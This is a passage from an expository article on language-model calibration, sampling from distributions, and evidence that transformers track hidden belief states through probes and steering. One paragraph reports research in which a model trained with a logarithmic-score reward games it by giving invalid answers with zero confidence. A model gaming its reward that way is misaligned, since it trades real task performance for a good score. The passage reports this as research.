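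Sharpening does harm where the remaining uncertainty is real, but the same formula helps when the network can tell the questions apart. A right answer then scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and with β = 0.1 the formula raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 99.6%.

The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of answers that earn the same reward, so in theory training should not change how likely two equally good stories are relative to each other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this may fail in practice. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution over all valid answers. With a small β, training then tends towards distributions concentrated on ever fewer valid answers, because the network can represent these distributions and they earn nearly full reward.

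### Overconfidence after post-training

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. When the models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on grade-school maths problems and overconfident on harder ones. To separate the effects of the post-training stages, the team compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised training only, and one with preference training as well. The base model and the supervised version, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The preference-trained version was much worse calibrated. Its last stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and is not a proper scoring rule.

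*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast when models were rewarded for correctness. Reinforcement learning gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised training but left most confidence values close to 1. Supervised training improved calibration.

The chat format might cause some of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained versions on the same plain prompts, and 0.22 for the post-trained versions in the chat format. Accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 72% after post-training and 73% in the chat format, but Brier scores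 got worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the extra correct answers.

The same team then put an identically worded answer in the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, the models gave the answer 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. This held across all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a more cautious estimate, though it doesn't make post-trained models as well calibrated as base models.

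Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions, then counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. Each base model gave 38 to 104 such answers, while each post-trained model gave 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase within each pair. In the most extreme case, the calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

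Part of that increase reflects higher confidence in all answers, including right ones. A fairer measure is how often a model is right when it is at least 95% confident. Calculated from the published counts, this is 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% for the post-trained ones. The confidence measure also overstates the probability of long answers, because it averages over tokens. If an answer has three tokens with a probability of 95% each, its confidence is recorded as 95%, but the probability of the whole answer is only 86%.

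Sampling more answers often doesn't expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, the model consistently repeated the same false name or fact in 68% of cases.

They attribute most of the damage to the changed parameters rather than the chat format, but their counts are less clear. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after post-training in the chat format, and 864 after post-training on plain prompts, so about half of the increase remained without the chat format. The share was a third for a Qwen model and a seventh for a Llama model. In the multiple-choice experiments, by contrast, more than four-fifths of the added calibration error remained. In both studies, post-training did harm even without the chat format, but how much of the harm remained seems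 to depend on the model and the kind of question.

These results come from models whose parameters are public, and it is unclear how far they apply to the strongest chatbots. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse.

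### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

A user can also tell a model which distribution to follow, for example by asking it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to do this in 200 separate conversations, and it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

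Over five such tasks, descriptions had an average total variation distance of 0.03 from the target. Single draws had a distance of 0.43 to 0.52, even with prompts that warned about the bias or supplied a sampling algorithm. Describing is easier because the prompt already contains the numbers, but the pattern also appeared on 100 opinion-survey questions where the prompt did not contain them. GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were at a distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it instead played 100 different respondents, its pooled replies were at a distance of 0.46.

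When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o output 42 in 78% of conversations. When instructed not to pick 42, it output 37 about half the time. Raising the temperature can't fix such lopsided distributions. On some tasks, the top token's logit was 14 points above the next one's, so a 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI allows at most 2.

People asked for a random number from 1 to 10 also choose 7 too often, so a preference for certain numbers is not by itself a failure of text prediction. A perfect predictor of human text would favour 7 too. But it should not give 7 nearly all the probability, as GPT-4o did when it chose 7 in 97% of conversations.

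Base models come much closer to an even spread. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that models gave each digit when prompted for a random one from 0 to 9. The 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo-3 gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to 3.

Jang and colleagues followed the change through OLMo-2, whose developers published the model after every stage of training. Its average distance from five target distributions was 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after supervised training, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training with rewards for correct answers. Longer training alone doesn't have this effect. A Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base and 0.540 for the instruction-trained version.

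The rise after supervised training could come from the training examples, even though this stage uses log loss and left Mistral fairly well calibrated on factual questions. Log loss measures only how well a model matches those examples. If they seldom contain many different replies to one request, the model can fit them well by giving a single reply with high confidence. This would make its random draws much worse but leave its calibration on factual questions largely intact.

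The failure matters when a task requires unpredictability. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to act as a security guard who can inspect one of four servers and should choose each equally often. An attacker who studies the guard's habits will target the server inspected least often. If the guard chooses evenly, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and another about 30%, so an attack on one of the other two would succeed 99.9% of the time. The models could state that choosing evenly was best. They could also use an externally supplied random number to draw from the right distribution, which is the practical solution when someone can specify that distribution.

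### Training calibration back

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence *c* along with its answer, and adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness. In the notation of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the reward is

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, and then equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability.

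Log loss is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work here. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for honest confidence is *p* minus the entropy of a binary outcome with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.3, using natural logarithms, that is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has an expected reward of 0, so the model can gain by choosing such an answer. It has this option because it chooses the answer on which it will be scored, whereas in next-token prediction the text fixes the outcome.

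In a small experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports good calibration from rewards that included a Brier score, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on maths questions. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

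Such a reward makes the stated confidence reliable but doesn't restore the spread of answers. On the group of questions where A is right 60% of the time, the best policy is still to answer A every time, now with a stated confidence of 60%.

Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, even when the model has little evidence for either. Huang and colleagues capped this gap at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. With Mistral-7B, the cap removed up to 35% of the confident errors that ordinary DPO produced over several passes through the data, and left performance on general reasoning tests unchanged.

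To repair the draws themselves, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, designed a reward that depends on how often the model gives each answer. They draw 64 answers to the same prompt. An answer *x* with target probability *q*(*x*) then receives

2[*q*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)],

where *f*(*x*) is the share of the other 63 draws that gave the same answer. If the target is 70/30 and 90% of the other draws are A, a draw of A earns −0.4 and a draw of B earns +0.4. When the model's frequencies match the target, neither answer has an advantage on average. Before a standard adjustment that subtracts the group's mean reward, this pushes the model straight down the slope of the squared distance between its distribution and the target, which is the penalty term in the Brier score.

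A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters originally gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. After about an hour of training on one processor, it gave 4%. The table shows results on 100 targets from kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would have by chance.

| Method | Sampling error | General knowledge test | Instruction-following test |
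|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| log loss on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| reward for matching frequencies | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training with log loss also corrected much of the sampling error, but it severely weakened other abilities. Training with the reward did not do this here, though it lowered the knowledge score by 2.1 points in a second experiment on survey questions and draws from an urn. With an error of 0.376, the model had improved on unfamiliar distributions but was still far from sampling them correctly.

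Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) got better results from log loss on a wider range of models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained small add-ons for 12 post-trained models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution. One version of the training supplied the exact probability of every possible next token, while the other supplied only numbers drawn from the distribution. The two worked about equally well, so individual samples were enough to teach a distribution here, as the theory of log loss predicts. The error typically fell by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training.

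The improvement often carried over to requests without numbers. When the team asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 times for a random city, name, animal or other item, 11% of its answers were distinct before training with exact probabilities and 49% afterwards. The share rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Scores on grade-school maths also dropped in many cases. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training the models to give short, immediate answers made them less likely to work through a problem.

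## Do predictors keep track of hidden states?

Calibration can be measured from a model's outputs, but outputs alone rarely show whether the network keeps track of a hidden state, such as what each beaker holds. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal activity. This works best with artificial text, because they know the hidden state at every point and can calculate the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to each possible state. Small transformers trained on such text do encode close approximations of these probabilities. The evidence from large language models is weaker, partly because researchers can often decode a quantity from a network's activity even when the network doesn't use it.

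### Updating beliefs in a hidden Markov model

In a hidden Markov model, like those in the MetaHMM experiment, the probabilities of the token and of the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit forever, so a possible output is 010011010. It has three hidden states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits either with equal probability.

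An ideal observer knows these rules but starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. The observer's belief state, written η, is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token *x*, let *T*ₓ be a table of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. When *x* appears, the belief state becomes

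η′ = η *T*ₓ / (η *T*ₓ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator takes every way of getting from an old state to a new one while emitting *x*, weights it by the probability of the old state, and adds up the ways that end in the same new state. The denominator is the sum of the resulting numbers, which is also the probability that the observer gave *x* beforehand. This is Bayes' rule, as in the earlier average over possible sources, except that the hidden fact can now change with every token.

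If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came up 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that a random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does.

| Text so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
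| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three different belief states in the table give even odds for the next token. After 01, the observer knows where the process is, and the next bit is random. After 10, the next bit is already determined, but the observer doesn't know whether it is a 0 or a 1. A predictor that didn't distinguish these two cases would predict the next token just as well as one that did.

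Suppose a predictor stores the same record for the texts 01 and 10, and a 0 comes next in both cases. The text 010 must then continue with 0, and the text 100 must continue with 1. If the predictor works only from its stored record and the newest token, it can't tell these texts apart. They are equally common, so its best forecast for the next token is 50/50. Its loss on that token is 1 bit, while the ideal observer's is zero.

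The same holds for any source. If two pasts lead to different distributions over the whole future, then at some later point they lead to different predictions for a single token, and a predictor that treats the two pasts as the same does worse there. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network must keep in memory everything from the past that bears on the entire future in order to predict each next token as well as possible. The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, which can access earlier tokens.

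### A fractal in the residual stream

To see whether transformers track hidden states, Shai and colleagues trained one on Mess3, a source that has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 85% of the time, so a letter is good but imperfect evidence of the current state. At each step, the state has a 90% chance of staying the same. An observer who starts with even odds and reads an A assigns the A state a probability of 85%. If a B follows, the probabilities become 36% for the A state, 59% for the B state and 5% for the C state.

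The observer never becomes certain, and different texts lead to different beliefs, so a source with only three hidden states produces infinitely many belief states. We can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Each new letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller patch near one corner. The three possible letters give three patches, the next letter puts three smaller patches inside each, and so on. The result is a fractal, which is unlikely to appear inside a network by accident.

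A transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer at each token position. In this network, the vector has 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded it in the final layer for all possible inputs. They then used ordinary linear regression to fit a linear probe, which estimates the ideal observer's probability for each hidden state as a constant plus a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. The estimates had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, and the fractal appeared when they were plotted. The network's training data contained only letters, not the hidden states.

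They also checked whether the regression could have produced the fractal by itself. Early in training, the fractal was blurred or missing, and it sharpened as the network's log loss fell. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which left the target fractal unchanged, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

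A second source, Random-Random-XOR, can show whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Mess3 can't show this because belief states that lie far apart in its triangle also give different next-token predictions. Random-Random-XOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. The team measured the distance between each pair of belief states as the probe read them from the network. The true distances between belief states accounted for these measurements with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

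For this second source, the probe recovered the geometry only from the vectors of all layers joined together, and it did poorly on the final layer alone. This makes sense because the final layer feeds directly into the next-token prediction, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear before they reach it.

The formula for updating beliefs takes tokens one after another, whereas a transformer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3-type sources gets around this. Its attention mechanism, which brings information from earlier positions to the current one, computes approximately

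P(*s*) + Σ [P(*s* | *z*ₙ) − P(*s*)],

where *s* is the current hidden state, *z*ₙ is the letter *n* places back, and the sum runs over all the letters so far. Each letter makes its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only evidence. Letters further back count for less, by a factor that follows from how quickly the hidden state changes. In one of their examples it is 0.55 per step.

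Bayes' rule would multiply the evidence from the letters instead of summing it, and the points this sum produces form a fractal with a different shape from the true belief geometry. The second half of the layer, which works on each position separately, then bends that fractal into something close to the true geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights and the intermediate fractal from the source's parameters, and the trained network matched both closely.

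### A perfect predictor without a belief state

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that a transformer can predict the next token perfectly without its final vector being a belief state. In their definition, a belief state is a vector that contains enough information to sample all the remaining text with the right probabilities.

Their counterexample is a language with two equally common texts, ACA and BCB. The best possible predictor loses 1 bit on the first letter and nothing afterwards. It must predict C after either first letter, so its final vector can be the same in both cases. If it is, that vector alone is not enough to predict the third letter. The network still predicts it correctly because, when it reaches C, it can use attention to look up the first letter.

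Even a model that predicts several tokens ahead can fail to keep track of the hidden state if it predicts each future position separately. Take the four texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means the next letter is doubled and S means it switches to the other letter. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model can therefore give the right probabilities for both positions from a vector that doesn't record whether the text began with D or S, even though AA can only follow D.

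The theorem and the fractal experiments are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. Hu and colleagues' result concerns the single vector that reaches the output at one position. In the ACA example, attention can retrieve the first letter only if it is still available somewhere in the network, but an early layer at the first position is enough. Random-Random-XOR fits this pattern, since the belief geometry is missing from the final vector but present in the layers taken together.

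But the theorem weakens the argument from good prediction to belief states. A recurrent network has to summarize the past, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every earlier position and can recompute a summary when needed. A belief state also doesn't have to be readable by a linear probe. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly. The fractal therefore shows what training tends to produce, which the theory suggested but didn't guarantee.

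*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations for why training would produce features that are useless for the next token. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because later positions will use it. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for the vector at a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from the loss on the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later losses, which propagate back to the vector through attention. The shared part bypasses the vector. It arises because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that training develops where it is useful also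 appears where it isn't.

One test used a task whose first half is random tokens and whose second half repeats the most frequent of them. In the first half, tracking the most frequent token so far can't improve the next prediction, but ordinary networks tracked it anyway. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached signal and used separate parameters for the two halves, a linear probe recovered that token much less well. Restoring either the signal or the shared parameters improved recovery. On a harder task that needs two steps of attention, networks without the pre-cached signal failed completely.

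The same method gave a similar result for a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The pre-cached and shared signals both had a detectable influence on the network's record of those squares, but the direct signal did not. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, these are the two signals that would train a transformer to distinguish 01 from 10.

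### Training a network to predict its own next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that does guarantee a belief state for a network that meets it perfectly. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's final vector at one position and the token that came next, and predicts the transformer's final vector at the following position. The transformer learns both to predict tokens and to make its vectors predictable to the second network.

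Suppose both objectives succeed completely, and call the final vector *h*. From *h* alone we can get the right distribution for the next token and draw a token from it. The second network turns *h* and that token into the next vector, which gives the right distribution for the token after that. We can repeat these two steps to draw the rest of the text with the right probabilities, so *h* is a belief state by definition.

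In the languages ACA and BCB, if A and B led to the same final vector, the second network could make only one prediction for what follows, given that vector and the letter C. But the vectors after AC and BC have to differ, because one must predict A and the other B. Both objectives can be satisfied only if the vectors after A and B already differ.

The earlier objection to predicting latents was that a squared-error loss rewards an average of the possible futures. That objection doesn't apply to this proof, because the second network receives the next token. The text up to and including that token fully determines an ordinary transformer's next vector, so no randomness is left to average over, as long as *h* holds the information needed to compute that vector.

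The theorem guarantees that *h* contains enough information, but *h* may contain far more than it needs. A vector that stored the entire text would meet both conditions, since the second network could append each new token. Any compression must come from the vector's limited size and from the way training works.

In practice, the added objective made some difference on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the hidden state is the current intersection. When two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the network with the added objective continued them identically 71% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary transformer. Its vectors effectively used 53 dimensions instead of 160. However, a network trained to predict several tokens ahead, which has no such guarantee, used only 58.

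The gains on ordinary language were small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The better version of the added objective raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but it slightly worsened prediction of held-out web text, raising perplexity from 10.52 to 10.88. On short children's stories, the new model showed no loss in next-token prediction, and probes could predict words up to 20 tokens ahead better from its vectors than from an ordinary transformer's, as one would expect if its vectors were closer to belief states.

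### What a linear probe can show

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the vector. It doesn't show that training put the information there, or that the network uses it.

On the first point, Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens, in three versions that differed in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. But as a useful control, he also probed identical untrained networks, and those probes did about as well. Probes given only the last four tokens did about as well in the clearest version and much better in the other two.

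The likely reason is that beliefs about these sources depend mostly on the last few tokens, and even a transformer with random parameters mixes recent tokens into each vector, so a linear probe can recover the beliefs from those vectors. This objection is weaker for the Mess3 result, because the fit to the fractal improved during training. Still, an untrained network is an easy comparison to run, and without it a high R² is little evidence that the network learned to track hidden states.

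Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing it and observing the effect on the output. X replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another text. If the network uses the recovered state, a replacement from a different state should change the prediction more than one from the same state. The difference between these two effects, measured as KL divergence, was 0.227 in the version with the clearest tokens, 0.072 in the middle version and 0.002 in the hardest, even though the probe in the hardest version still had an R² of 0.78.

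Shai and colleagues hadn't tested this for Mess3. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested it on the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). The original kind of probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but when the team moved the vector along the probe's directions to install a different belief, the network's predictions barely changed.

The fault lay in the regression. Divide the vector's variation into independent directions. In a direction where the activity has variance σ² and covariance *c* with the belief, the probe's weight is

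*w* = *c* / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of only 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The probe relies most heavily on a direction in which the activity hardly moves. With λ/*n* at 0.01, the two weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

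In the Mess3 network, more than 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay in one direction along which the activations barely varied. Emneby and colleagues therefore tried a range of penalties and kept the one that produced the best directions for steering the output.

| How the directions were found (Mess3) | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
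| regression with the best penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| direct search for directions that steer | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe with the penalty recovers beliefs about 40 times less accurately, and the fractal it produces is visibly distorted. But moving a belief along the probe's directions changes the network's predictions almost exactly as the theory requires. This supports the original claim better than the original probe did, because it shows that the network uses an internal belief to predict. The original probe's near-perfect fractal came partly from faint traces that the network doesn't use.

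The same thing happened when the team probed Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model, for the birth years of well-known people. Swapping one person's value for another's along the ordinary probe's direction had no effect. With the best penalty, the swap roughly halved the error in the predicted decade.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

The sources so far have at most a handful of states and a few tokens, and these make up the whole language. In real text, any hidden variable is one of thousands that affect the next token, and nobody can write down the true probabilities. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closer to real text by adding one known variable to text that a language model wrote.

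Jerpelea generated the text with Gemma-2-2B, a base model from Google. He picked eight unrelated directions in the model's internal activity, each corresponding to some feature of text, and pushed the activity along one of them at every token. A hidden Markov chain on a ring of eight states determined which direction he used. At each token, the chain had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. The resulting 400,000 documents read like slightly garbled web pages, and a reader would not notice the hidden pattern. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on this text alone.

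Running Gemma under each of the eight directions and applying the update formula simulates an ideal observer here. A linear probe on the new network's best layer matched this observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess.

Even the ideal observer is often wrong because the evidence is weak. Each token carries about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of information about the state, and the state lasts about 20 tokens. That adds up to between 1 and 2 nats, less than the 2.08 nats needed to identify one of eight equally likely states.

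Two control networks help interpret the 0.49. The first was trained on text that Gemma wrote without any pushing. Probes on it matched the beliefs poorly but guessed the state better than chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in normal text. The second was trained on text written with the same eight directions, but the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven states instead of only to a neighbour. On the ring documents, probes on this network reached an R² of 0.41 and identified the right state 52% of the time.

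Most of the network's success therefore comes from recognizing the eight features, which requires no knowledge of how the state moves. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the network having learned the ring. He checked this on the part of each document before the state first changed, where the rules for changing can't improve predictions. The two networks did equally well there.

The ring also affected how the network represents the states. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity over each state's tokens, again using only the opening stretches to exclude any trace of a previous state. He then fitted a circle to the eight averages under each of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring. The true order fitted best, whereas in both control networks it ranked somewhere in the middle. The circle explains only 38% of the variation among the averages, so it is only part of a more complicated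 arrangement.

This is the best evidence so far that next-token training on text resembling ordinary language teaches a network a hidden variable and the rules for how it changes. It comes from a single configuration, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or the ring. That is a real gap given *Pretty Linear Liars*, though his probes did penalize large weights.

A full belief state over many hidden variables would be impractically large, because it needs a probability for every combination of their states. Ten independent variables with eight states each have over a billion combinations. If the beliefs about them also stay independent, ten separate lists of eight probabilities carry the same information. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up by Shai's group, predicts that transformers store such beliefs in separate subspaces at right angles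 to one another. According to Jerpelea, the group found nearly this arrangement in networks trained on artificial tokens.

### Belief states in large pretrained models

A large language model can also be given a sequence from an unfamiliar hidden Markov model in its prompt, and it then has to infer the rules as well as the current state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models long sequences from 75 such sources. With enough context, the language models' predictions generally approached the ideal ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered a noisy version of the belief triangle, including its fractal-like structure. When the researchers changed the activity along the probe's directions, the predictions shifted in line with the new belief.

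They also found two clear cases where the model doesn't use information that the probe can read. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe worked well in Qwen's first three layers, but replacing the entire vector there had no effect on the prediction. Later layers can presumably still look up the earlier symbols, as in the ACA example. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, the probe again had a high R², but replacing the entire vector didn't steer the model.

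Dai and colleagues conclude that the models don't carry out the exact token-by-token update, and think the models approximate it by fitting a predictor to the last few symbols as they read. Changing the models' activity to match such a predictor had more effect than changing it to match the other practical methods they tried. The evidence is indirect, because changing the activity to match the ideal observer's belief also steered Qwen, and that belief and the fitted predictor usually agree when recent symbols carry most of the information.

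Beliefs about a smoothly varying quantity need not lie in a flat shape like a triangle. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean followed quickly. The predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle, as expected from a predictor uncertain about what had changed.

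Inside the model, the vectors for different means lay along a curve. When the team moved a vector in a straight line from the position for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700, the prediction at the halfway point was centred on 500 but much too wide, because the line had left the curve. Moving it along the curve instead kept the spread closer to the right value. A single linear probe was accurate only for means close to one another, so the team used a family of probes, each covering its own part of the range.

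To study real prose, researchers first have to define the hidden variable. *Stories in Space* (2026) proposes that the belief state partway through a story is a probability distribution over emotions such as happiness, anger and fear. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched Gemma-2-9B without choosing the variables in advance. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that had split the activity in one layer into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. He then grouped related features and found thirteen groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with four corners.

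Such a shape can arise without any belief state if different features cover different regions of it. Levinson reasoned that if the position inside the shape is a mixture of beliefs, it should predict the next token's probabilities better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. But three random groups make for a very small comparison. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups 29% of the time.

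Only one group also responded to steering. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person, though the second-person corner was too vague for an automated judge to recognize. Steering the model towards a corner produced the intended kind of text 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best random group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

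## Can a predictor do well without a model of the world?

A hypothetical machine has two hidden states, red and green. In both states it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after each symbol it has a 10% chance of changing state. Its output has the same distribution as the tosses of a fair coin, which has no hidden state. A predictor that gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 has the lowest possible loss on either source, 1 bit per symbol, and no one can tell from the output, however long, which source produced it.

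Suppose a machine emits 0s and 1s with equal probability and changes colour exactly when it emits a 1. Anyone who knows the starting colour can work out the current one by counting the 1s. But the colour doesn't affect the next symbol, so counting never lowers the loss, and training doesn't reward a network for doing it. The colour could still matter to someone using the machine, for instance if it is safe to open only when green.

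A good predictor needs to distinguish two pasts only if they lead to different distributions over future text. Here, pasts that end in red and pasts that end in green lead to the same distribution. Even perfect prediction can therefore reveal a hidden state only to the extent that the state affects the text.

### When prediction identifies hidden variables

The parameters of a hidden Markov model are the probabilities of moving between states and of emitting each token. *Masked prediction tasks* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether the best possible predictor for the model determines these parameters, up to a relabeling of the states, depends on how much the predictor has to predict.

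Their method yields pairs of sources such as these two, which both have three hidden states and emit the letters A, B and C. At each step, the state has a 90% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. In the first source, each state emits its own letter 66% of the time and each of the other two 17% of the time. In the second, each state emits its own letter 59% of the time, the next letter in the cycle 38% of the time and the remaining letter 3% of the time.

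Given only the previous letter, both sources have a 46.9% probability of repeating it and a 26.5% probability of emitting each of the others. The sources also give the same probabilities for the letter any number of places ahead. A predictor that receives one letter and predicts one other letter can therefore give exactly the right probabilities without determining what the hidden states do. Two letters of context are enough to tell the sources apart. After AA, the probability of another A is 55.2% in the first source and 49.5% in the second.

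Liu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, jointly predicting two tokens from a third identifies the parameters. A perfect next-token predictor gives this joint prediction too, because the chain rule combines its successive predictions into a joint one. Perfect next-token prediction is therefore also enough to identify the parameters under those conditions.

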